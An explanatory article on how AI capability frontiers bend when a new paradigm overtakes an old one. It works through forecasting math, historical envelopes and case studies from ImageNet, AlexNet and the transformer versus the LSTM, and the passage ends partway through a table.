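# Kinks in the AI performance frontier when a successor paradigm overtakes the incumbent

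## What is the performance frontier, and what is a kink in it?

The performance frontier of a technology is the best performance that any system of its kind delivers at a given date. For aircraft speed, the frontier is the speed record. Propeller aircraft held it first, then jets, and then aircraft with ramjets, which have no spinning compressor and use the aircraft's own speed to compress the incoming air. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about AI forecasts, attributes the record to three or four such generations of technology. Engineers gradually improved each one until it reached its limits, and then a better technology replaced it. The essay presents this as its author's understanding, not as settled history. It also says the record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h, the limit of ramjets, because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything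 better.

The history of AI can be drawn the same way. A paradigm here is a family of AI methods that improve along a common path. Examples are recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, transformers, which process many words at once, and models trained to reason at length before they answer. The incumbent is the paradigm that performs best now, the successor is the one that later overtakes it, and the crossover is the moment when it does. At a crossover, the frontier's height does not jump, but its slope, which is the pace of improvement, changes suddenly, and this change in slope is called a kink.

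Forecasters extend the slope of the frontier to estimate when AI will reach some level, so an unforeseen kink makes their dates wrong. Researchers start from the same slope when they estimate r, which measures whether progress would accelerate or fade if AI systems did AI research. They can mistake a kink for the effect of this feedback.

### S-curves, and what counts as the frontier

Most drawings of this kind assume that each paradigm follows an S-curve: slow improvement at first, then fast, then a flattening towards a ceiling. The encyclopedia entry *Forecasting, Technological* divides the curve into three stages. In the first, the new technology struggles to make headway against its competitors. In the second it has proved superior and pushes them out, and in the third its growth levels off. The usual formula is the logistic function,

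P(t) = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt)),

where P is performance, t is time, L is the ceiling, b sets how fast the curve climbs and a sets how far below the ceiling it starts.

Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explains this pattern of progress by barriers and breakthroughs. A few scientists and inventors work on a well-known barrier for years, sometimes decades, with several false starts, before anyone has a working prototype. Turning the prototype into a product takes more years. Flight is his typical case, since the Wright brothers' first successful machine was still far from ready for the market. Once the barrier is overcome, progress can be rapid. Research yields most just after the breakthrough and steadily less after that, until the field reaches the next barrier.

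The obstacle often lies outside the technology. Seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, knew that accurate navigation needed a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb. The solution was a spring-wound chronometer, but good spring steel was hard to make until Huntsman developed his crucible process in the 1740s. A paradigm's long stay at the bottom of its S-curve can therefore be poor evidence of how high the curve will go.

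The ceiling is just as hard to estimate from early data, because the lower part of a logistic curve looks almost exponential. Astral Codex Ten collects cases in which forecasters predicted the flattening too early. Official projections of solar power, for instance, had yearly installations levelling off in edition after edition while actual installations kept growing. Forecasters have also set the ceiling too high. Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a survey published by NATO's aerospace advisory group in 1977, reproduces a chart of the speed of American combat aircraft with a logistic curve rising to a "natural limit" of 17,400 miles per hour (about 28,000 km/h), the speed of a body in orbit. That is eight times the record at which aircraft stopped. Orbital velocity may be a sensible ceiling for flight in general, but it was the wrong one for the engines that people were actually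 going to build.

With several paradigms in play, the frontier at any date is the highest of their curves:

F(t) = max { P₁(t), P₂(t), P₃(t), … }.

The upper edge of these curves is their envelope, and its shape depends on which systems the person drawing it includes. Hetman illustrates envelopes with a chart of speed that covers trains, cars, piston-engined aircraft, gas turbines and rockets. Because the chart includes rockets, its frontier keeps climbing long after the aircraft record has gone flat. In AI, the best score any model reaches at any price and the best score for under a dollar a task are different frontiers. A new paradigm may overtake the incumbent on one years before the other, so any claim about a kink applies only to a particular measure and a particular rule for which systems to include.

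### Why the successor stays out of sight

A successor usually starts out worse than the incumbent, because the incumbent has had years of refinement and the successor is still at the start of its S-curve. The first aeroplanes were slower than the express trains of their day, so a record of only the fastest way to travel would have left them out.

A small invented example shows what this does to the record. Suppose that the incumbent scores 50 on some test and gains 2 points a year, while the successor scores 30 and gains 7. (Straight lines will do here, although real curves bend.)

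| Year | Incumbent | Successor | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 54 | 44 | 54 |
| 4 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 6 | 62 | 72 | 72 |
| 8 | 66 | 86 | 86 |

For four years the last column is the same as the incumbent's. The successor improves more than three times as fast throughout, but this doesn't affect the frontier while the successor is behind, because the frontier is the higher of the two scores. Then, in year 4, the frontier's slope rises from 2 points a year to 7. No one made a discovery that year and neither paradigm changed its pace, so the acceleration comes entirely from counting only the best system.

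So even careful measurement of the frontier alone can't show that a kink is coming. The early signs are in the scores of systems behind the frontier, which a list of records leaves out.

Writers differ on whether the successor takes over before the incumbent is exhausted. Hetman states, as one of the assumptions behind envelope curves, that the newest and most efficient system takes over before the old one has used up its possibilities. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) writes that a paradigm provides exponential growth until its potential runs out, and a new approach then replaces it. The kink is larger if the incumbent has already flattened, because the frontier then goes from nearly level to steep, and most people looking at the chart will notice. If the incumbent is still improving at a good rate, the same successor produces a slight bend that could easily be mistaken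 for noise.

### Kinks, level jumps and discontinuities

In the table, the frontier score rises through 58 and every value after it. In a level jump, the frontier instead rises at once, skipping the values in between. If developers had kept the successor in a laboratory until it scored 68 and then released it in year 4, the frontier would have gone from 58 to 68 in a day.

The third term, discontinuity, comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a web page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.) A discontinuity occurs when a single advance pushes a measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.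 AI Impacts gives the example of computer chess, where the records show a discontinuity in 2007 worth a little over five years.

So the size of a discontinuity is the jump in level divided by the old slope. The jump from 58 to 68 is 10 points, or five years of progress at the old rate of 2 points a year. On a test where the frontier had been gaining 10 points a year, the same jump would equal one year of progress, and few people would call it a break with the past. Expressing jumps in years lets us compare metrics as different as chess ratings and aircraft speeds. But the result depends on how someone chooses to extend the old trend, and AI Impacts says it does this by judgment. A straight line and an exponential through the same points can give quite different numbers of years.

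AI Impacts finds that discontinuities of more than about ten years of progress are rare in measures that people care about. When it wrote the page, it had verified about five and found several other likely cases, but had not finished searching. It also excludes measures that start from zero, since the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. The same problem arises when a paradigm is tracked by a measure on which only that paradigm can score. A frontier drawn across all paradigms mostly avoids this problem, because older methods have usually made some progress on the same task.

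In principle, then, a kink is a discontinuity of size zero, but in practice the two can be hard to separate. Developers release AI models one at a time, so every real frontier rises in steps, and a kink appears as steps that become taller or more frequent. Infrequent testing makes the two even harder to tell apart. Someone who tests the systems in the table only in years 0, 4 and 8 would see scores of 50 and 58, expect 66, and find 86. That is 20 points, or ten years, ahead of the trend, and it would look like a single jump. By AI Impacts' measure it would be a large and rare discontinuity, even though the underlying frontier never jumped.

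Progress can also accelerate smoothly, with the slope rising gradually and without a kink. AI Impacts puts an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI, in this category. It says such a process would "not strictly be a discontinuity" because each step is only slightly faster than the one before, but that it could amount to much the same thing from a human point of view if the rate grew quickly enough.

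Changing the scale of measurement can remove smooth acceleration but not a kink. For example, an exponential curve becomes a straight line when a researcher plots the logarithm of the score. The kink remains because any smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the crossover by the same factor, so the ratio between them (7 to 2 in the table) does not change. Researchers don't agree on a natural unit of AI capability, and their choice can affect whether progress is "accelerating", but it should not affect whether progress has a kink, provided that the measurements are dense enough to show one.

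### Where the envelope came from

Technological forecasting became a structured discipline only after the Second World War. A short history from the National Academies attributes this to the American government's wish to identify technologies of military importance. By the 1960s the field was large enough to need surveys, and Jantsch (1967) wrote one for the OECD, *Technological forecasting in perspective*. Ten years later, Hetman treated it as the starting point for a series of attempts to classify forecasting methods.

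Robert Ayres is the person most closely associated with envelope curves. He published a chapter on the technique in 1968 and a book on technological forecasting the year after. In *Turning point* (Ayres, 2006), he calls these his "defense" of the method, which suggests that it had critics by then.

In Hetman's method, the forecaster plots the overlapping life-cycle curves of successive techniques that serve the same function, then draws a smooth line that touches each curve. On a logarithmic scale this line is often straight, and the forecaster extends it. The method is attractive because its forecasts can go beyond the ceiling of any one technique and even allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. But a smooth line rounds off the kinks where one technique overtakes another. Hetman also describes a variant, the "functional capability curve", which keeps the kinks because it takes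 the maximum over all techniques at each date. This is the envelope as defined above.

He had some doubts about the method. He noted that the literature had been recycling the same examples for a decade, and he expected the envelope itself to bend into an S-curve in the long run. His chart of speed extends past chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft, on a time axis that ends in 2000. An envelope continues only if there is a successor and someone pays to develop it, and a line through past successes is not evidence of either. Ayres later had similar doubts. He had argued for extending trends because an economy has a great deal of inertia, but by 2006 he no longer thought that anyone could take exponential growth until 2100 for granted. One reason was that the efficiency with which industrial societies turn energy into useful work had improved most before 1970, and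 he saw no replacement for the old sources of improvement. More recent academic work relies more on statistics and less on drawing trend lines. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, summarizes a decade of Oxford research on time-series models of performance curves.

Kurzweil applied the same picture to computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the speed a thousand dollars would buy, and sorted them into five paradigms: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each took over as the one before it ran out of room to improve. He had expected a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the line curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

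Kurzweil attributed this to feedback. He argued that people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, and that more money flows into a technology as it becomes more effective, so the rate of growth increases. His figures fit another explanation about as well. The doubling time shortens in 1950 and again in 1966, a few years after the arrival of the transistor and the integrated circuit, which he dates to around 1947 and around 1958. A frontier would look roughly like that without feedback if each successor had a steeper curve than the technology it replaced. The dates are too coarse to decide between the two explanations, and 1950 may just be a convenient round number.

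## What shape does the frontier take when one paradigm overtakes another?

Take the simplest case, with only two paradigms. Let f₁(t) be the incumbent's performance at date t and f₂(t) the successor's, and suppose that both change smoothly. As before, the frontier is the higher of the two, F(t) = max { f₁(t), f₂(t) }, and from this alone it follows that its slope cannot fall at a crossover. Call the date of the crossover t\*, and let g = f₂ − f₁ be the successor's lead. Just before t\* the lead is negative, because the incumbent is still ahead, and at t\* it is zero. So over any short period of length h that ends at t\*, the lead has risen, and its average rate of change, (g(t\*) − g(t\* − h))/h, is positive. As h shrinks, this average approaches the slope of g at t\*, and a limit of positive numbers can't be negative. Therefore

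f₂′(t\*) ≥ f₁′(t\*).

The frontier follows the incumbent's curve, f₁, until t\* and the successor's curve, f₂, afterwards. The successor starts below the incumbent and must improve faster to catch up, so the frontier's slope rises at t\*, or stays the same if the two curves have equal slopes there.

Economists know this shape from problems in which someone chooses between a few distinct options. *A General and Intuitive Envelope Theorem* (Clausen and Strub, 2013) gives the example of a worker who either works or relaxes, depending on his savings. His best attainable well-being is the higher of two curves, and at the level of savings where he is indifferent between them, the value of a little more saving jumps up. (The paper calls this upward jump in slope a "downward kink", after the direction in which the corner points.) The paper's method also gives a proof for any number of paradigms.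 At every date the leading paradigm's smooth curve touches the frontier and never rises above it. The frontier's slope therefore can't suddenly fall, because no smooth curve could touch such a corner from below. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) proves a general theorem which implies that wherever the frontier has a slope, it equals the slope of the leader's curve.

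Since crossovers can only speed the frontier up, a slowdown has to come from within the leading paradigm, usually because its S-curve is flattening. The frontier therefore slows gradually but speeds up suddenly at crossovers.

Exceptions occur only when an assumption fails. If a government cut off a developer's supply of chips overnight, the leading paradigm's own curve would have a corner, and so would the frontier. If a company withdrew the best system from sale, the best *available* performance would drop, although the record would not change.

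### A worked example

Suppose that performance is software efficiency, meaning how much an algorithm gets out of a fixed amount of computation, and count it in doublings. A score of 10 then stands for 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the original efficiency. The two paradigms are

f₁(t) = 10 / (1 + e^(−0.8(t − 5)))

f₂(t) = 20 / (1 + e^(−0.6(t − 10))).

The incumbent has a ceiling of 10 doublings and improves fastest in year 5. The successor has a ceiling of 20 doublings and improves fastest in year 10.

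| Year | Incumbent | Successor | Frontier | Frontier's slope (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 0.9 |

The curves cross near t = 9.94, at about 9.8 doublings. A logistic curve f with ceiling L and rate b has slope b·f·(1 − f/L). At the crossover, the slope is 0.15 doublings a year for the incumbent and 3.0 for the successor, so the frontier's rate of progress immediately rises twentyfold.

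But the incumbent had nearly stopped improving by then. Its best pace, in year 5, was 2.0 doublings a year, and the successor's best pace is only 1.5 times that. The twentyfold figure combines this 1.5-fold advantage with the incumbent's slowdown to less than a thirteenth of its best pace.

Someone working from real data can't measure slopes at an instant and has to average over some period, which gives other speed-ups. Averaging over two years on each side of the crossover gives a speed-up of about 8, while four years on each side gives about 2.8. All of these numbers are correct, so a claim that progress "became N times faster" means very little without a stated baseline.

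The new slope is also a poor guide to the future. The successor happens to overtake the incumbent almost exactly at its own midpoint, so its slope will never be steeper than 3.0. Extending that slope for ten years would give nearly 40 doublings, twice what the paradigm can deliver.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026, depend on the baseline in just this way. Anthropic scored its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, and Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about this result, reports that if the trend breaks at an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. *Overview*, an online summary of the document Anthropic published with the model, gives a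 range of 1.86 to 4.3 across different break points.

### What a change of scale does

Switching to a new scale that is smooth and rises with performance preserves a kink's direction and the ratio between its slopes, because it multiplies both slopes by the same factor. The difference between the slopes does change, so a claim that the pace rose by some number of points a year depends partly on the scale. In the example, the slope rises by about 2.85 doublings a year. If the researcher instead reports efficiency as a multiple of its starting value, the frontier at the crossover stands at about 900, and its slope goes from about 92 a year to about 1,870. That is a rise of nearly 1,800 a year, with the ratio still at twenty.

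The ratio is independent of the scale only at the crossover. Averages over a period cover different levels of performance before and after, and the conversion factor between scales differs at those levels. Comparing the two years before with the two years after gave a speed-up of 8 in doublings, but it gives 112 in multiples of the starting efficiency. Since every real measurement is an average, the choice of scale matters more in practice than the constant ratio suggests.

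A test with a maximum score can also hide a kink. Near the maximum, even large gains in ability barely move the score, so both slopes are close to zero and noise obscures the ratio between them. A scale that bends sharply can instead show a kink that isn't there. For example, on a pass-or-fail test with a single threshold, a model that improves steadily will seem to improve suddenly.

### What blurs a kink

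Few real frontiers have a corner as clean as the one in the example. One reason is that a successor overtakes the incumbent at different dates on different tasks. Suppose there are ten tests, the incumbent gains 2 points a year on each and the successor 7, and the successor takes the lead on one more test every six months. If we average the best score on each test, each crossover adds half a point a year to the average's growth rate, which rises from 2 to 7 points a year over four and a half years. The average would look like it was accelerating smoothly, even though the best score on every test has a sharp kink.

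This depends on the order of the arithmetic. If an index averages each paradigm's ten scores first and then takes the higher average, the frontier has a single kink, from 2 to 7, in the middle of the period. At that date, someone who picked the best system for each test would score about 3 points more than either paradigm does on its own. The ECI is closer to this kind of index, because it gives each model one score and takes the highest as the frontier, although its method is more elaborate than an average. It should therefore keep a kink that a chart of the best result on each benchmark would smooth away, but its frontier doesn't show the successor's early wins on particular tasks at all.

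Hybrid systems blur a kink further. Developers can send each request to whichever system handles it better, so the combined product's overall score is the average of the better scores on each request. They can also build the successor on top of the incumbent, as when they train an existing language model to reason at length. Either way, the incumbent still contributes after the supposed crossover, so the frontier is no longer just the higher of the two curves.

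Measurement error also makes kinks harder to date. In the ECI scores published in 2026 by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, GPT-5 has a score of 150.0, with an interval from 147.3 to 156.3. That interval is nine points wide, while the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released eight months later, is eleven points. Part of the uncertainty is probably common to all the models, since their intervals are skewed in the same direction, and a common error would not affect the slope much. Even so, a modest kink would be difficult to date to within a few months.

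### What turns a kink into a level jump

Conversely, a gap in the record makes a kink look like a leap. Suppose that in the worked example nobody releases a version of the successor until a year after the crossover. The frontier then rises by 2.8 doublings in a day. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier pace it equals. At the incumbent's final pace, this one would be a discontinuity of about 19 years, although neither curve jumped. If the first release comes seven weeks after the crossover instead, the step is 0.4 doublings and the discontinuity is under three years. It is still that large because the method divides the step by the old slope, which was nearly flat.

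The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year before that, and by Epoch AI's count no later model has led for much more than three months. The frontier therefore has far fewer points in 2023 than in the period since, so differences between the two periods partly reflect release schedules.

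Secrecy has the same effect as infrequent release. While a company withholds its best system, the public frontier lags behind the actual one, then catches up in a jump. Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public because it could find security holes in widely used software. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, could think of only one earlier model, GPT-2, whose developer had held it back completely. Epoch AI's table also lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians, dated May 2026, as unreleased and without a score. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the table gives a publication date of December 2024 and a release date of April 2025, so the same step can move by four months depending on which date is used.

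The Mythos jump was moderate. According to Anthropic, as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the model sat about 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later and was only about 1.0 point above the line. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't move the frontier. We can't tell from one high point whether the frontier jumped or kinked. After a jump, later record-setting models would run parallel to the old line, while after a kink they would pull further and further away from it.

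Sometimes a successor is already ahead when anyone first measures it, so there is no early data on it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* describes the clearest case. A superconductor carries current without resistance, but only below its critical temperature. Between 1911 and 1986, researchers raised the record for that temperature from about 4 kelvin to less than 30. Theory apparently put the limit near 30. Then a new class of ceramics reached 35 kelvin in 1986 and 93 in 1987, which AI Impacts counts as 26 and 140 years of progress at the old rate. The slope also rose, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year, so a crossover can produce a jump in level and a kink together. Nobody saw the ceramics climb gradually past the old record because a given material has a fixed critical temperature and nobody had been testing this family while its results were worse. This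 is less likely with an AI paradigm because developers usually have to train and scale up weaker versions first, but they may never make those versions public.

### Max, sum and product

Taking the maximum makes sense when the user picks one of two substitute technologies. If each technology does part of the work, their outputs should be added. If one makes the other more effective, multiplying is a better description. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) take this last approach in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, multiplying an S-curve for base language models by one for reasoning.

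The shape of the frontier depends heavily on the choice of rule. The next table applies all three rules to the two paradigms in the worked example and gives the slope in doublings a year. The sum adds raw efficiencies, and the product multiplies them, which is the same as adding their doublings.

| Year | Max | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
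| 10 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Under the max rule, progress almost stops and then abruptly speeds up. Under the sum rule, the same change takes a bit over two years. In year 9, before the successor takes the lead, the total is already growing more than twice as fast as the incumbent alone. Under the product rule, the change is hardly visible because the successor speeds up while the incumbent slows down, and the total grows at a fairly steady 2.5 to 3.2 doublings a year from year 5 to year 10. An analyst with only that total would have no reason to suspect two paradigms.

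Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses a formula that covers all of these rules. Economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

With a = 1 it is the sum of x and y. As a grows it approaches the maximum, and as a falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Hanson treats a = 0 as the product. (Strictly, that needs weights on x and y that add up to one, and the result is then a weighted geometric mean.)

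If x and y grow exponentially at rates g₁ and g₂, the growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two. The weight on the faster one itself follows an S-curve and takes

ln 81 / (a·(g₂ − g₁)) ≈ 4.4 / (a·(g₂ − g₁))

years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. This measures how blurred a transition is: doubling a halves the time it takes, and only in the limit of the maximum does it become a true kink.

Hanson fitted the formula to 54 estimates of world economic output over two million years, treating hunting, farming and industry as modes of growth that doubled output every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. He found a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, a fairly sharp transition, and a = 0.094 for the change to industry, a very gradual one. The expression above then gives about 2,400 years for the first transition, less than three of farming's doubling times, and about 430 years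 for the second, nearly seventy of industry's. The industrial transition took fewer years but was far more gradual relative to the new mode's doubling time. Hanson's explanation is that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry.

The early data are rough, though, and in the fit the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020, so Hanson doubts that "farming" and "industry" are the right names for the last two modes. A simpler explanation for the gradual change is that industrialisation reached different countries at different dates, so the world total would look smooth even if each country had switched abruptly.

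He also argues that a new mode should exist in small quantities well before it affects the total, which applies to successors in general. His candidate for such a mode is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

The product rule's behavior depends on the units of the S-curves. In the worked example, the curves are logistic in doublings. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about products of S-curves that are logistic in raw performance, with midpoints evenly spaced in time. If each factor initially grows at rate one, the product first grows exponentially at a rate equal to the number of factors. The rate then drops by about one each time a factor saturates, and progress levels off after the last one. The growth rate of such a product never rises, because the growth rate of a logistic curve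 only falls over time. A kink is therefore impossible under that rule unless a new factor is added, and their fitted model allows for this by letting the reasoning factor start at one instead of near zero.

### Many small S-curves or a few large ones

Long exponential trends are often made up of S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as a superposition of many S-curves, and *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) likewise models AI development as a multi-logistic process. Whether kinks are visible between the S-curves depends mainly on how long each curve takes to rise compared with the gap before the next one.

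Suppose a new technology arrives every D years and each adds the same number of doublings along a logistic curve, taking W years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. The total number of doublings then grows along a straight line on average, but its slope rises and falls once every D years.

| Rise time ÷ gap (W/D) | Lowest slope, relative to the average | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
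| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

If each paradigm's rise takes half as long as the gap between paradigms, progress visibly stops and starts. If it takes twice as long as the gap, the ripple is half a per cent, too small to detect in any data set on AI. A field could therefore go from visible waves to an apparently perfect exponential just because new paradigms began to arrive four times as often.

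Real innovations vary in size and arrive at irregular intervals. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* predicts that this variety will produce almost random fluctuations around the trend. If innovations are equally large and arrive at random, the typical swing in the slope is roughly 0.86/√N, where N is the average number that arrive during one rise time. The swing is about 9 per cent when N is 100 but over 40 per cent when N is 4, which is large enough for an accidental cluster of innovations to look like a new paradigm.

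The number of S-curves also depends on how closely one looks. *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of the field, cites work by Modis showing that a big S-curve can break down into a cascade of smaller ones. A single paradigm on a fifty-year chart may be a dozen on a five-year chart. This doesn't make kinks arbitrary, but a crossover between two small curves won't show on the longer chart. A successor leaves a bend there only if it adds a lot compared with everything else under way at the time.

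Moore's law may have such bends. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, measured transistors per square millimetre on the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. They used density because transistors per chip also rise when chips get bigger. They found six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They compared the models using a statistic that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The usual version of Moore's law, two exponentials with a break in the early 1970s, scored −26. Two large S-curves scored −40, and the six waves scored −46.

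The waves were a little over eight years apart on average, so the ratio of rise time to gap is about 0.7, well inside the range where the ripple should be visible. The evidence for exactly six waves is weaker. Burg and Ausubel used an algorithm that looked for a steep rise followed by several flat years and gave preference to the flat stretches, and going from two curves to six improved the score much less than going from exponentials to two curves. Some of the flat years may also reflect when the company chose to sell new chips, since, as Burg and Ausubel point out, a manufacturer has good reason to keep earning from an established product before replacing it.

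## Did deep learning and the transformer leave kinks in the record?

If the envelope picture fits AI, a change of paradigm should leave a lasting rise in the frontier's slope, and the successor should have been improving below the frontier beforehand. Two changes are old enough to test this. In 2012, deep neural networks overtook hand-designed methods in image recognition. From 2017, the transformer replaced the previously leading kind of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), as the basis of language models.

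### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

From 2010 to 2017, researchers entered programs in a yearly contest built on ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. Each program had to sort unseen photographs into 1,000 categories. It could make five guesses per photograph, and it scored an error if all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner | Error (%) | Halvings of the error per year, since the row above |
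|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 0.91 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 0.33 |

The error rates up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest by its organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues. The last two come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The winners of 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed features, such as summaries of edges and textures, to a statistical classifier. AlexNet, built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, was a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. It had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned its own features from raw pixels.

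*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a 2020 case study by AI Impacts, measures how far AlexNet stood above the earlier trend. The ImageNet contest was only two years old, so the trend is a line through two points. AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous" and therefore did the calculation on three scales. The raw error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in a year, and continuing at that pace would have given 23.4 per cent in 2012. AlexNet beat that by 7 points, or about three years of progress at the old pace. The jump is four years on the logarithm of the error rate and six on its reciprocal. AI Impacts finds these two scales more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50 to 49 per cent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1. All three results fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity.

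A trend based on two data points is sensitive to small changes in either one. If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, the jump in raw error would have been more than six years instead of three.

The frontier's slope also rose after AlexNet and stayed higher, as it would after a kink. From 2012 to 2015 the error halved 0.73 times a year, nearly six times the pace of 2010–11. In percentage points, the pace rose less than twofold, from 2.4 to 4.3 a year, and on the reciprocal of the error it rose about 22-fold. Progress sped up on all three scales, but the size of the speed-up depends on the scale.

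It is harder to say whether there was also a level jump. In raw points, the error fell by 9.4 in 2012, almost twice as much as in any later year. On the logarithmic scale, it fell by more in both 2014 and 2015. Extending the pace of 2012–15 backwards from AlexNet gives an error of 25.8 per cent about eleven months before the 2012 contest. So a frontier that changed pace soon after the 2011 contest, with no jump, would have reached AlexNet's score on time. A yearly contest can't separate the two cases, and the jump of three to six years may be just a kink measured by infrequent tests.

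The scores of the losing entries show the incumbent's side of the crossover. The runner-up in 2012, which used the older methods, had an error of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The incumbent had apparently stalled, at least for that year, which made the kink larger.

According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody submitted a deep learning model to the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* traces convolutional networks, the kind AlexNet used, back to LeNet in about 1998. But three of the method's pioneers, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" these networks before the 2012 contest. Nobody knows what a good convolutional network would have scored in 2010, so we can't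 tell from the record whether the successor climbed gradually past the incumbent or was already well ahead when someone first entered one.

The contest also grew after AlexNet's victory, from 21 teams in the previous three years combined to 24 in 2013 alone and 36 in 2014. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. Some of the steeper slope after 2012 must come from the extra people. The crossover probably made the successor's curve steeper by drawing researchers to deep learning, whereas in the simple envelope each paradigm's curve is fixed in advance.

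Other tasks switched to deep learning at different times. In the contest's detection task, programs had to find and outline every object in a picture. The 2013 winners, from the University of Amsterdam, still relied on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. A year later, almost all teams built their systems on convolutional networks, and the best detection score nearly doubled. Averaging scores from the two tasks would therefore make the kink harder to see.

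### The transformer and the LSTM

Language models had no yearly contest of this kind, so the evidence is less direct. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 test results for models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how much training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, a model needed to reach a given level of performance. The requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period.

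In their preferred model, algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate, so it can't show a kink even if there was one. They also tried versions in which the benefit of scaling up differs between architectures or changes over time, and these fitted the data about as well. The historical scores are therefore too noisy for us to distinguish a steady trend from one that bends when the transformer arrives.

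Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a different route and trained the old and new designs side by side. They built transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, trained them on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. They then compared the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and they put this floor at 1.9. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations and more, the remaining loss followed a power law in compute, C:

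loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α),

with α = 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows.

The transformer's "compute-equivalent gain" is the LSTM's compute divided by the compute required for a transformer to reach the same loss. Setting the two power laws equal shows that the gain grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is now the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

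| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the floor | 7.9× | small-scale experiments |
| Loss of 2.5 above the floor | 29× | small-scale experiments |
| Compute of notable models in 2017 | about 77× | extrapolation |
| Compute of notable models in 2023 | 352× | extrapolation |

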